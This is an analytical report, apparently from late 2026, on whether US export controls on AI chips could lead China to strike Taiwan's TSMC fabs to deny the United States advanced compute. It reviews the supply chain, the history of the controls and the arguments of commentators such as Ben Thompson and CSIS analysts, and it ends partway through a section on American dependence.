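# Denial attacks on advanced chip supply chains: judging whether a state that is cut off would strike its rival's supply

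## Advanced chips, export controls and the meaning of denial

A denial attack is meant to stop a rival from having something, whether or not the attacker can have it. Here, that means the advanced chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The United States restricts China's access to these chips. American firms design the best of them but rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. Most of TSMC's advanced factories are in Taiwan, an island about a hundred miles from China's coast that Beijing claims as its own territory. Some analysts worry that if China can't get the best chips, it could come to prefer that nobody has them.

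Assessing that worry requires knowing roughly how an AI chip is made and what American law forbids. It also requires care with the word "denial", which writers on the subject use for at least four different things.

### One chip, from design to package

The H200, an AI processor from the American company Nvidia, is a good chip to follow because the US and Chinese governments both spent 2026 deciding whether Chinese companies could have it.

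Nvidia designs the H200 in California but owns no factory that could make it. Its engineers lay out billions of transistors with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which simulates a circuit and translates it into instructions for a factory. Two American firms, Cadence and Synopsys, lead the EDA market, and Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025) puts the American share of EDA and licensed circuit designs at 68%.

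The finished design goes to TSMC, a foundry, which makes chips that other companies have designed. Its fabs (chip factories) build up each circuit in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. This can take 700 steps and a dozen weeks or more of round-the-clock work, according to *Semiconductors and Taiwan’s “Silicon Shield”* (2022), a paper from the Stimson Center, a think tank. The hardest steps are lithography, in which a machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. For processors like the H200, TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. Each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build, according to MacroPolo, a website on China's economy.

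Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older generation, are easier to obtain. ASML and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon all sell them. A fab that lacks EUV can still print fairly fine patterns with DUV by exposing the same layer several times, as Chinese fabs do, but this takes longer and spoils more chips.

A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so the H200 also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Three firms make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. The H200 carries 141 gigabytes of it, and Nvidia's newer B300 carries 288. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 memory accounted for about two-thirds of the component cost of leading American AI chips.

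The last step is advanced packaging. TSMC places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin sheet of silicon wiring, a method known as CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC therefore both makes the processor and joins it to its memory, and it does most of this work in Taiwan.

The main bottleneck in advanced chip production changes from year to year. Epoch AI found that packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory then replaced it and will probably remain the tightest through 2027. But a peacetime shortage is a poor guide to which supplies an attacker could cut off. Memory is scarce but comes from three suppliers, while EUV machines come from only one, as does packaging for the leading American designs.

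China has companies at nearly every stage, most of them well behind the leaders. Huawei designs AI chips under the name Ascend. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the main Chinese foundry, makes chips at "7 nanometres", which is a label for a generation of technology, not a measurement of anything on the chip. The H200 belongs to the next generation, 5 nanometres. Changxin Memory Technologies leads the Chinese effort on HBM. China is stronger in packaging, where MacroPolo lists JCET among the dominant firms. It is furthest behind in lithography. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, relays reports that Huawei is testing an EUV prototype and hopes for volume production in 2027.

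### American controls, from Huawei to December 2026

The restrictions began with individual companies. The first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American firms may not export listed goods without a licence. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export rules, extended American export law to any firm anywhere that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). TSMC's fabs run on American equipment, so the rule applied to TSMC, and Huawei lost its best supplier. Washington also widened its rules on military users to cover more Chinese buyers, including SMIC, according to CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, a Georgetown University study. Chipmaking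 machines had already become an issue in 2018, when a Chinese buyer ordered an EUV machine from ASML and paid part of the price. The United States pressed the Dutch government to stop the sale, and ASML never delivered the machine.

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration extended its export controls from particular companies to China as a whole. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the 2022 rule as covering advanced computing chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* called the policy "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". That seems right, because the policy was meant to hold back China's AI industry, whereas earlier measures punished individual firms for specific conduct.

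Companies found ways around the controls, and regulators revised them. The 2022 rule restricted chips partly by how fast they could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result to China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In 2023 BIS switched to measures of total processing performance and performance per unit of chip area, and Nvidia brought out the H20, a weaker chip that fell below the new limits. Chinese manufacturing also surprised the regulators. In September 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor, although the controls were meant to hold Chinese fabs at 14 to 16 nanometres. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* treats the phone as the starkest example of American officials' habit of underestimating Chinese ingenuity.

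In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to HBM and packaging equipment and added 140 more organisations to the Entity List. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes the purposes as the same as in 2022, the first being to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Chinese buyers had time to prepare, and Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped them 7 million stacks of HBM in that month alone.

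Policy then reversed more than once. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into three tiers and would have rationed chips to the middle one. The second Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It stopped unrestricted sales of the H20, then allowed sales in August in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December 2025, after a summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, President Trump agreed to sales of Nvidia's H200, "its second-best AI chip" according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), this time for 25%. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) notes that Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips remained excluded. The legal change came in January 2026,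 when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and anything weaker.

Few of the chips reached Chinese data centres. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. But Beijing, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology, restricted the imports. By November around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Chinese officials withheld approval, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

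Meanwhile, the United States tightened other rules. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that its licence requirements for advanced chips also cover foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, wherever they operate. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says the retreat from the Diffusion Rule had left this unclear. A larger change took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been renting time on Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, which gave them computing power without bringing the chips into China. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the end of this practice, at least in its legal form.

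*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the new rule. Exporters now need a licence for chips that they know will go into a data centre serving Chinese-owned companies above a threshold of 12 million points of "total processing performance". An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips, whereas leading laboratories train models on clusters of 100,000. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences as well, with an exception for many American-owned operations. The rule also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule and makes it harder for foundries to accept advanced designs from customers that BIS has not cleared. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole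 that let China rent Nvidia hardware* points out that, in practice, this puts TSMC further out of reach of Chinese designers.

Congress may go further before the end of the year. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of the more capable DUV machines and the servicing of machines that Chinese fabs already own, and would give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). Since SMIC makes its best chips on DUV machines, the law would directly target this workaround. 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, a Taiwanese news report of 5 December, describes an effort to add the bill to the annual defence act despite vocal objections from the Netherlands and the European Commission.

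In early December 2026, China is only partly cut off. It cannot lawfully obtain Nvidia's best chips or an EUV machine, but it could have had far more H200s than it took. Smugglers bring in others, in numbers that nobody has measured well. The H200s in Hong Kong are evidence against the view that Beijing is already desperate, because a government that regarded this year's computing power as a matter of survival would presumably have let them in. Perhaps Chinese officials were bargaining, or protecting Huawei's home market to become independent sooner. Either way, their restraint indicates how they rank compute today, but it is weak evidence about what they would do if they came to believe that the United States was pulling away for good.

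### Four meanings of "denial"

In the export-control literature, denial usually means refusing to sell, as when the United States denies China the Blackwell chip. Nobody damages anything, and the main cost to the denying side is lost business.

In this report, a "denial attack" means destroying or disabling the source of a rival's supply when the attacker benefits only from what the rival loses. The Allied bombing of Germany's synthetic-fuel plants in 1944 was a denial attack, because the Allies had plenty of oil and no use for the plants.

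Denial can also mean destroying one's own assets before an enemy can capture them. Soviet engineers blew up their own dam on the Dnieper in August 1941 as the German army approached. A similar proposal for Taiwan is that Taiwan or the United States should destroy TSMC's fabs if China invades. China would target the same fabs in a denial attack, but here the other side would destroy them to leave China with nothing worth taking. An article about "denying TSMC to China" is probably about this kind of denial.

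In strategic theory, deterrence by denial means discouraging an act by making it unlikely to succeed. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder, writing around 1960, contrasted it with deterrence by punishment, which discourages an act by threatening to inflict harm afterwards. *The Strategy of Denial*, Elbridge Colby's 2021 book on American strategy towards China, uses "denial" to mean an American and allied defence strong enough that China could not seize and hold Taiwan. Applied to chips, deterrence by denial would mean making a strike on the supply pointless, for example by building enough advanced fabs outside Taiwan that the United States would lose little time. The terms are easy to confuse, because deterrence by denial is one possible way to prevent a denial attack.

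People also confuse preventive and preemptive attacks, partly because governments prefer the word "preemptive". A state attacks preemptively when it believes the enemy is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's strike on the Egyptian air force in June 1967, though historians dispute how close Egypt was to attacking. An attack is preventive when the state believes its rival will be stronger later, so that fighting or striking now is better than waiting. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq was years from having a bomb. The 2002 US National Security Strategy used "preemptive" for action against threats so distant that most scholars would call the action preventive.

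A denial attack on chip supply would be preventive, because it would reduce the computing power the United States could add in the future. The chips already in American data centres would keep working even if every fab in Taiwan stopped. A Chinese leadership that expected an American strike next week would therefore gain almost nothing by hitting TSMC. Preventive attackers can also wait to see whether the future they fear arrives, an option that preemptive attackers believe they lack. Anyone who argues that China would attack has to explain why its leaders would consider waiting worse.

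### The silicon shield

The older idea of a "silicon shield" points the opposite way. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase in a 2000 newspaper article and a 2001 book, both of which argued that Taiwan's place in the electronics industry protected it from Chinese attack. The phrase covers two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that China would hold back because its own economy needs Taiwanese chips, and the second is that the United States would defend Taiwan because the American economy needs them.

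The Stimson Center paper, published in August 2022, two months before the October controls, made the first claim, that China's electronics manufacturers relied on TSMC for most of their chips and an attack would be ruinous for them. Export controls weaken that claim by cutting China's purchases from Taiwan, and with them its incentive not to attack. They do so only in part, because they cover the most advanced chips and leave China free to buy the ordinary ones used in cars and washing machines. American reliance on Taiwan gives Washington a reason to defend the island but also makes the island's fabs a more valuable target.

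### Why a lead in AI might be worth a war

All this would matter much less if AI were just another industry. It may be more than that because it could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. A country that had AGI first could use it to design weapons, break into enemy networks, find submarines and mobile missiles, and do AI research. A lead of months might then grow into a decisive advantage, large enough for that country to impose its will on rivals and keep its position. CSIS reports a belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach AGI will found a "hundred-year dynasty". Others doubt it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued that great powers rose in past industrial revolutions by spreading new technologies through their whole economies over decades, and that inventing them first mattered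 less. A modest nuclear force that survives a first strike can also deter a far more advanced opponent, unless AI makes it possible to disarm that force. And according to the CSIS paper, China needs fewer chips than the United States, only enough in one place for one Chinese laboratory to keep up. Nobody can settle this dispute yet, but the chance of an attack depends on which side the leaders in Beijing come to believe.

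### The question to judge

An estimate of how likely China is to launch a denial attack should count only attacks on the supply of advanced chips that are meant mainly to stop the United States from having them. China might invade or blockade Taiwan for reasons that long predate AI, and the fabs might stop as a result. That would be a catastrophe for chip supply but not a denial attack, and counting it as one would make the estimate far too high.

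This analysis begins with the most persuasive form of the argument that export controls turn Taiwan's fabs into a target. The strength of that argument depends on how much each side would lose and how long an attack would set the United States back. With estimates of both, we can model China's choice as a game and see which assumptions drive the result. We can also check the argument against how states have behaved when rivals cut them off from something vital. China also has quieter ways to deny chips, and it would have to consider retaliation and the chance that someone else destroys the factories first. A numerical estimate of the risk is worth making only after considering all of these factors.

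## The argument that cutting China off makes Taiwan's chip factories a target

At its strongest, the argument has six premises:

1. China gets little from TSMC. Export controls already keep TSMC's best AI chips from Chinese buyers, so China would lose few of them if the fabs stopped.
2. The United States depends on TSMC. American firms can't buy leading AI chips in comparable numbers anywhere else.
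3. Advanced AI may give the country that gets it first a decisive advantage, including a military one.
4. China's leaders believe this, and they expect the United States to get there first.
5. An attack on the fabs would delay the United States for long enough to change that.
6. China could bear the cost. Its leaders would rather accept a war, sanctions and a wrecked economy than live under lasting American dominance.

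If all six premises hold, Beijing would prefer that nobody has the chips. Its leaders could attack without being reckless if they were convinced that waiting would be worse. The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that China has no way to get the same result with smaller losses.

The two claims about dependence are factual, and in the next section we measure what each side would lose. We will test the claim about delay using estimates of how long the fabs would take to replace. To judge whether the consequences would be bearable, we need to model the decision and consider how the United States might retaliate. The historical cases show whether states in a similar position have reasoned this way, and we test the unstated premise by comparing an attack with quieter methods. Nobody can yet test whether AI confers a decisive advantage, but we can examine whether China's leaders think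 it does.

### Ben Thompson's version

Much of the argument's influence comes from Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, a newsletter on the business of technology, and lived in Taipei off and on for two decades. He made an early version in 2020, when Washington barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, warning that cutting China off would weaken TSMC's value as a deterrent to war.

Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, from February 2025, adds AI to this argument. Thompson says that waiting has so far been prudent for China because its position has improved every year. The military balance with Taiwan has swung in its favour, Russia can send it oil and food overland, and it dominates manufacturing. But if the United States is about to develop AI that matters in war, and China can't follow, he argues that "the prudent course is to move sooner rather than later".

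Thompson notes that TSMC also makes many of the cheap, older chips used in cars and refrigerators. American companies have little reason to build fabs for these chips while TSMC exists, but China is building many. Thompson thinks this gives Beijing another motive to target TSMC, because without it the United States would be short of basic chips as well as AI processors.

In 2025 Thompson wrote loosely of China making "a move on Taiwan". He was more specific in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* in January 2026. He wrote that Chinese missiles could easily destroy the fabs without an invasion, and that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's "optimal strategy" would become "taking TSMC off of the board". In March he told TBPN, a technology talk show, that bombing TSMC would be optimal in that situation despite all the consequences.

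Thompson is describing what China would do under certain conditions, which he doesn't claim hold today. "Optimal" is still a strong word, because he doesn't estimate how long losing TSMC would delay the United States or how much China would suffer in the war that followed. China would also have to strike before the United States had AI that powerful, because by then the United States would already have the chips to run it, and those would survive an attack on Taiwan. Chinese leaders would be starting a war based on a forecast about a technology that didn't exist yet, which makes the premise about their beliefs much harder to satisfy.

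He proposes making China depend on TSMC again. Chinese companies, including Huawei, could have their chips made at TSMC and buy chips from Nvidia. Washington would meanwhile close the loopholes in its controls on chipmaking machines, so that SMIC and other Chinese fabs fell behind and their customers had to go to Taiwan. It would also subsidise American fabs for older chips and pay to bring customers to Intel, so that the United States could eventually do without Taiwan.

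Thompson admits that this would "unleash China in terms of AI" and that tighter controls on machines might push China into developing its own. He has also softened the proposal. In 2025 he wanted China to have Nvidia's best chips, but on TBPN he spoke of chips "a generation or two behind". Stratechery's *Tough Decisions and Tradeoffs* includes a summary of his follow-up article, in which he conceded that ending the chip ban might be a mistake and hoped that people who wanted more controls would admit they could be wrong too.

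The remedy could reduce the danger by giving China something to lose in Taiwan and by narrowing the American lead that China is supposed to fear. Selling Nvidia chips mostly narrows the lead. An H200 already in a Chinese data centre would keep working whatever happened to TSMC, so China would lose only future deliveries. Access to the foundry gives China more to lose, because a company that designs its chips for TSMC's production lines can't quickly have them made elsewhere. But the ban on machines partly undoes the reassurance, because China would have good chips only for as long as Washington allowed. After the reversals of the past few years, Chinese leaders would have little reason to expect that access to last.

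### China's reluctance to depend on American chips

Washington tried part of this remedy when President Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China. Thompson approved of the decision, and Stratechery's *Taiwan*, an index of his articles on the subject, describes it as a return to longstanding American policy. But restoring China's dependence also requires Beijing to be willing to buy the chips, which it hasn't been.

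The pattern started before the H200. In the summer of 2025, after Trump agreed to let China buy the weaker H20, Beijing ordered regulators to investigate whether Nvidia's chips had "loopholes and back doors", according to the historian Chris Miller in *Trump wants China "addicted" to Nvidia chips. Beijing has other ideas*. That September, China's internet regulator told Alibaba, ByteDance and others to cancel their orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025). Several of the companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips.

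The H200 sold little better at first. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, an American commerce official, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Sales rose in the autumn, until Nvidia stopped shipping. Officially, at least, American policy on these older chips hasn't hardened. In late November, Scott Bessent saw no need to restrict them further, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

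Beijing's reluctance is easy to understand, since Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, spoke of getting China "addicted" to American AI technology. Some Chinese commentators fear this. ChinaTalk's *H200s Sale*, a collection of Chinese reactions, includes a warning that dependence on Nvidia might be impossible to reverse.

China still gets chips from TSMC. In August 2025 the analyst Lennart Heim, then at the think tank RAND, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that TSMC could make chips for almost any Chinese company except Huawei, provided they weren't AI chips. Miller added that most of the advanced chips Taiwan sells to China are for phones and personal computers. So the premise that China gets little from TSMC holds for AI processors but is doubtful for other chips.

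### The case for keeping the controls

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the most prominent opponent of selling China advanced chips. In a Bloomberg interview at Davos in January 2026, quoted by Stratechery, he called it "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The underlying case, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, is that America's greatest advantage in AI is its access to far more compute, and selling the H200 would give much of that advantage away.

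Heim estimated China's 2025 output of Huawei's AI chips at 200,000, against around 10 million for the American side. Forecasters expected Nvidia to sell China a million H20s, which would have been five times what Huawei could make, so Heim cared more about limiting how many chips China could buy than about the exact quality of each one. Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* sets out a middle position, in which the controls exist to stop China from training frontier models, and banning a chip that is mainly good for running finished models could upset a balance that favours the United States.

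Controls might make war less likely. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, suggests that if American and Taiwanese forces had much better AI, a leader in Beijing might conclude that China had no chance of winning and decide not to attack. This is plausible once the better weapons are in service. Before then, the prospect of those weapons would tempt China to strike early, so a growing American lead could be dangerous for some years and stabilising afterwards.

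Amodei and Thompson disagree less about AI than it might seem. If advanced chips are comparable to nuclear weapons, the United States has a strong reason to withhold them and China has a strong reason to respond. People who doubt that AI is so powerful should worry less about both selling chips and an attack. It is inconsistent to treat AI as decisive when defending export controls but as just another industry when assessing the risk to Taiwan. Thompson grants that the case against selling is "totally legitimate" and that Amodei has acknowledged that bombing Taiwan would slow AI down, but roughly speaking, he thinks Amodei gives that possibility far too little weight.

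Amodei could still be right about the policy. Selling chips would certainly strengthen China's AI, whereas an attack on TSMC may be very unlikely with or without the sales. This argument for sales works only if they would reduce the chance of an attack by enough to justify strengthening China's AI, and Thompson does not estimate that reduction. Others, including Graylin in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, question the assumption, shared by Thompson and Amodei, that the first country to reach AGI would win a permanent advantage.

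### A closing window

Thompson explains why China might act sooner than it had planned. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (August 2025), by Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's CSET, adds a reason why China might not be able to delay. TSMC had begun making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona that year and had promised to invest more than $100 billion in fabs, packaging and research there. As that capacity grows, the United States loses less if Taiwan's fabs stop, so China gains less by stopping them. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030, partly because chips made in Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging. They wrote that China has a "shrinking window of opportunity" until then.

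Several political events fall in 2027 and 2028, about when some AI executives expect AGI. Xi has ordered the Chinese military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, the Communist Party holds a congress late that year, and both Taiwan and the United States elect presidents in 2028. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see this combination as volatile, which is fair, though Xi's order doesn't mean he has decided to invade.

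The investment has since grown. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, cites $250 billion for ten plants. Construction may still be too slow, as labour and water are both short. Sherry Hsiao, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026), notes that President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029, but she doubts that Taiwanese investment will make a meaningful difference before the AI race reaches a decisive stage.

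A closing window means that if China is ever going to attack for this reason, it should do so early, but it doesn't mean that attacking is better than not attacking. China's own chips are also improving, and a country that expects to catch up has a reason not to attack.

The window also depends on when China's leaders expect AGI. If they expected it next year, they would know that an attack would come too late, because American laboratories could build AGI with the chips they already had. If they expected it in the 2040s, the United States would have plenty of time to replace what it had lost. An attack makes most sense if they expect AGI a few years after the strike, when the loss of chips would hurt the United States most. To act on the window, Xi would have to believe in AGI and be fairly confident of when it will arrive, and most AI researchers lack that confidence.

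The move to Arizona also has an uncertain effect on how much China would risk by attacking. If the United States needed Taiwan less, it might be less willing to fight for it, and China would risk less. Goldstein worries instead that TSMC's investment will give Washington a larger stake in protecting the island. He argues that guarding TSMC's fabs cannot justify going to war with China. If American leaders came to agree, and Beijing knew it, the claim that China could bear the consequences of an attack would become more believable.

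Powers-Riggs and Bresnick claim only that the pressure to disrupt American progress could grow if China's leaders came to believe that they were falling irrevocably behind. They consider Taiwan's status "fundamentally a political issue for China" and expect politics to remain the main influence on Beijing's decisions. They also note that China's economy is fragile, and that corruption scandals and a lack of combat experience raise doubts about its military. Beijing may also be betting that the excitement over AGI is overblown, since it seems more interested in putting AI to use in areas such as robotics.

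### Destroying, seizing and isolating the fabs

Much of the debate is hard to follow because commentators move between three different things that China might do.

| China's action | Effect on the fabs | Effect on the United States | What China gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying | Production ends until someone rebuilds | Loses new chips for a long time | Only its rival's loss |
| Seizing | China holds them, if they survive the fighting | Loses new chips for a long time | Taiwan, and fabs that it probably couldn't run |
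| Isolating | They stand intact but can't ship chips or receive materials | Loses new chips for as long as the blockade lasts | Leverage, and the option of stopping |

China probably couldn't run captured fabs because they need equipment and support from the United States and its allies, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China’s Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* explained in 2023. Destroying the fabs would be the clearest case of a denial attack, whereas most of China's possible reasons for a blockade concern Taiwan itself.

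Thompson wrote of an unspecified "move on Taiwan" in 2025 and of missiles in 2026. The subtitle of Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's article mentions "taking Taiwan", but the text refers in one place to stanching the flow of chips and in another to cutting off American access "through military action", which could mean any of the three. On ChinaTalk, Schneider began by discussing whether chip sales would make China less likely to invade, and ended by ridiculing the idea that China would bomb Taiwan because "if we can't have toys no-one can".

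Evidence about one action doesn't automatically apply to the others. Xi's order to be ready by 2027 concerns an invasion, and it would make sense even if AI didn't exist. China couldn't run captured fabs, which is a good reason not to invade for the sake of chips, but this has no bearing on whether China would destroy the fabs.

### Hsiao's reply, and China's plans to do without TSMC

Hsiao's article is the most direct recent reply. She argues that the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance for Washington more than for Beijing. China's leaders wanted the island long before language models existed, Xi has tied his legacy to getting it, and their interest doesn't depend on any economic benefit. China also seems to be planning for an AI industry that doesn't rely on TSMC, and Hsiao reasons that Xi would be unlikely to reduce Chinese companies' dependence on Taiwan's fabs if he wanted the island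 for them.

Her main evidence is a proposal that the Financial Times reported in July 2026. Chinese regulators had asked companies for their views on stopping overseas chipmakers, including TSMC, from making advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance, according to The Standard's *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips FT reports*. They had not yet decided. Tom's Hardware's *China is considering export controls on AI technologies* called this perhaps the most controversial of the measures under discussion, because TSMC is clearly ahead of SMIC and Chinese designers would be giving up better chips.

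This is a good reply to anyone who thinks China would invade to capture the fabs, but Thompson doesn't think that. He worries that once China no longer needs TSMC, it will have less to lose by destroying it. Hsiao's evidence seems at first to confirm Thompson's argument, because the less Chinese companies buy from Taiwan, the less China loses if the fabs stop.

But a government would forbid its companies to use the world's best foundry only if it expected domestic fabs to become good enough. Leaders who expect that don't believe they are falling behind for good. So the same policy supports the premise that China has little to lose and undermines the premise that it is desperate. If SMIC catches up, China will have little reason to attack. The danger is that China gives up TSMC and SMIC then stalls, which would leave China with nothing to lose in Taiwan and no other way to compete. For now,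 the policy seems to weaken the argument slightly, because it suggests that the government thinks it has time. It is poor evidence of hostile intent, since any country that had watched Washington cut off Huawei in 2020 would want its own supply.

Hsiao's point about politics is stronger than her point about TSMC, and it supports a broader conclusion than she draws. If China's leaders want Taiwan for reasons of national history, attacking only the fabs would be a strange way to pursue that, because it would risk war with the United States and turn the Taiwanese even more firmly against unification without gaining the island. Leaders willing to take that risk would more likely try to take Taiwan too. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick have this in mind when they write of achieving two objectives at once. AI might affect the timing of such a war, but denying chips to the United States wouldn't be its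 main purpose.

Politics also limits what Thompson's remedy could achieve. The 2023 Council on Foreign Relations article accepts that China's reliance on Taiwanese chips gives it more to lose by using force, but argues that Beijing would almost certainly attack anyway if Taiwan formally declared independence. Schneider guesses that chips would be "about the 12th thing" on a Chinese leader's mind when deciding on war, after factors such as politics in Beijing and Taipei, the reliability of the Chinese military, how willing the United States seemed to fight for Taiwan, and how willing Japan was to let American forces fight from its territory. Heim accepts Thompson's argument only "on the margin".

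Schneider is probably right about a decision to invade under present conditions. His ranking is a less convincing reply to Thompson, who asks what China would do if AI were about to make its military obsolete. Chips would then rank higher, because they would determine whether China could win any later war.

### What China's leaders believe

The argument is weakest in its evidence that China's leaders accept its premises. Thompson, in his two articles, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick all infer China's motive from its situation, and none of them quotes a Chinese official, scholar or military writer who discusses destroying TSMC.

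The official statements cited in this debate are little help. TweakTown's *China pushing to ban foreign chips from being used for AI inference* quotes the foreign ministry's standard line that "containment and suppression" will not hold back China's development, which doesn't mention TSMC. Xi called Taiwan "the most important issue in China-U.S. relations" when he met Trump in May 2026, according to Chinese state media, but Beijing has said this for decades. Chinese executives have been more open about chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick quote the head of Huawei's cloud business, who admitted in 2024 that China had limited computing power, and cite the head of DeepSeek, who called the lack of advanced chips his company's greatest challenge. These remarks show that the controls hurt, but they fall well short of showing that anyone in Beijing would go to war over them.

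This evidence is thin, and more public statements might not improve it much. A government considering an attack would keep quiet about it, and one worried about falling behind would probably still project confidence.

China's behaviour is a better guide. Miller doubts that Xi is "AI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI will soon transform everything. He pointed out in 2025 that SMIC was still using its scarce 7-nanometre production lines to make large numbers of smartphone chips, an odd choice for a country that thought it was in a race for AGI. China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which Heim noted in the same discussion, could also explain this, because without memory SMIC might not have been able to use those lines to produce more finished AI chips. But the H200s that Chinese officials left waiting in Hong Kong also suggest a lack of urgency. Hsiao reports that Kimi K3, a model that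 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, alarmed Washington and Silicon Valley, and that most observers measure the American lead in months. If Chinese leaders also see the lead as that small, they have little cause for despair.

This evidence suggests that China's leaders consider AI very important but don't expect the next few years to settle everything. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think that faster American progress, continued controls and the language of American officials could all force Beijing to reassess. They quote David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, who said that neither country could risk letting the other develop "a decisive advantage". If Chinese leaders came to agree with him, they would probably clear the H200s through customs and move SMIC's best lines from phones to AI chips well before they considered a war.

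## Measuring what each side would lose

The argument for a denial attack holds only if a shutdown of Taiwan's factories would cut off most of the United States' new AI chips but few of China's. One way to measure this asymmetry is to estimate how much of the compute each country is about to add depends on work in Taiwan.

Call that share *s*, and suppose that a country's total compute would normally grow by a factor of *g* over the next year. If it starts with an amount *C*, new chips would add (*g* − 1)*C*, and the stoppage removes a share *s* of that addition. After a year the country is missing this fraction of the compute it would otherwise have had:

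loss = *s* × (1 − 1/*g*)

Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power of all Nvidia chips in use grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019 to 2024. At that pace, a country that got every new chip through Taiwan would be missing 57% of its expected compute a year after losing that supply. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold, it would be missing a third. This calculation leaves out chips in warehouses and old chips that wear out. It also covers only the first year, and the total damage depends on how long the factories take to replace.

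### American dependence in late 2026

The most quoted figures for American dependence on Taiwan include phone and computer processors, and nobody seems to publish a current figure for AI chips alone. techovedas' *TSMC Accelerates Arizona Fab to 2027* reports a statement by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that 95% of America's advanced chips come from Taiwan. *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (McCallion, 2022) puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced logic chips at over 92%. The work done at TSMC's Arizona plants is better evidence of American dependence than either figure.

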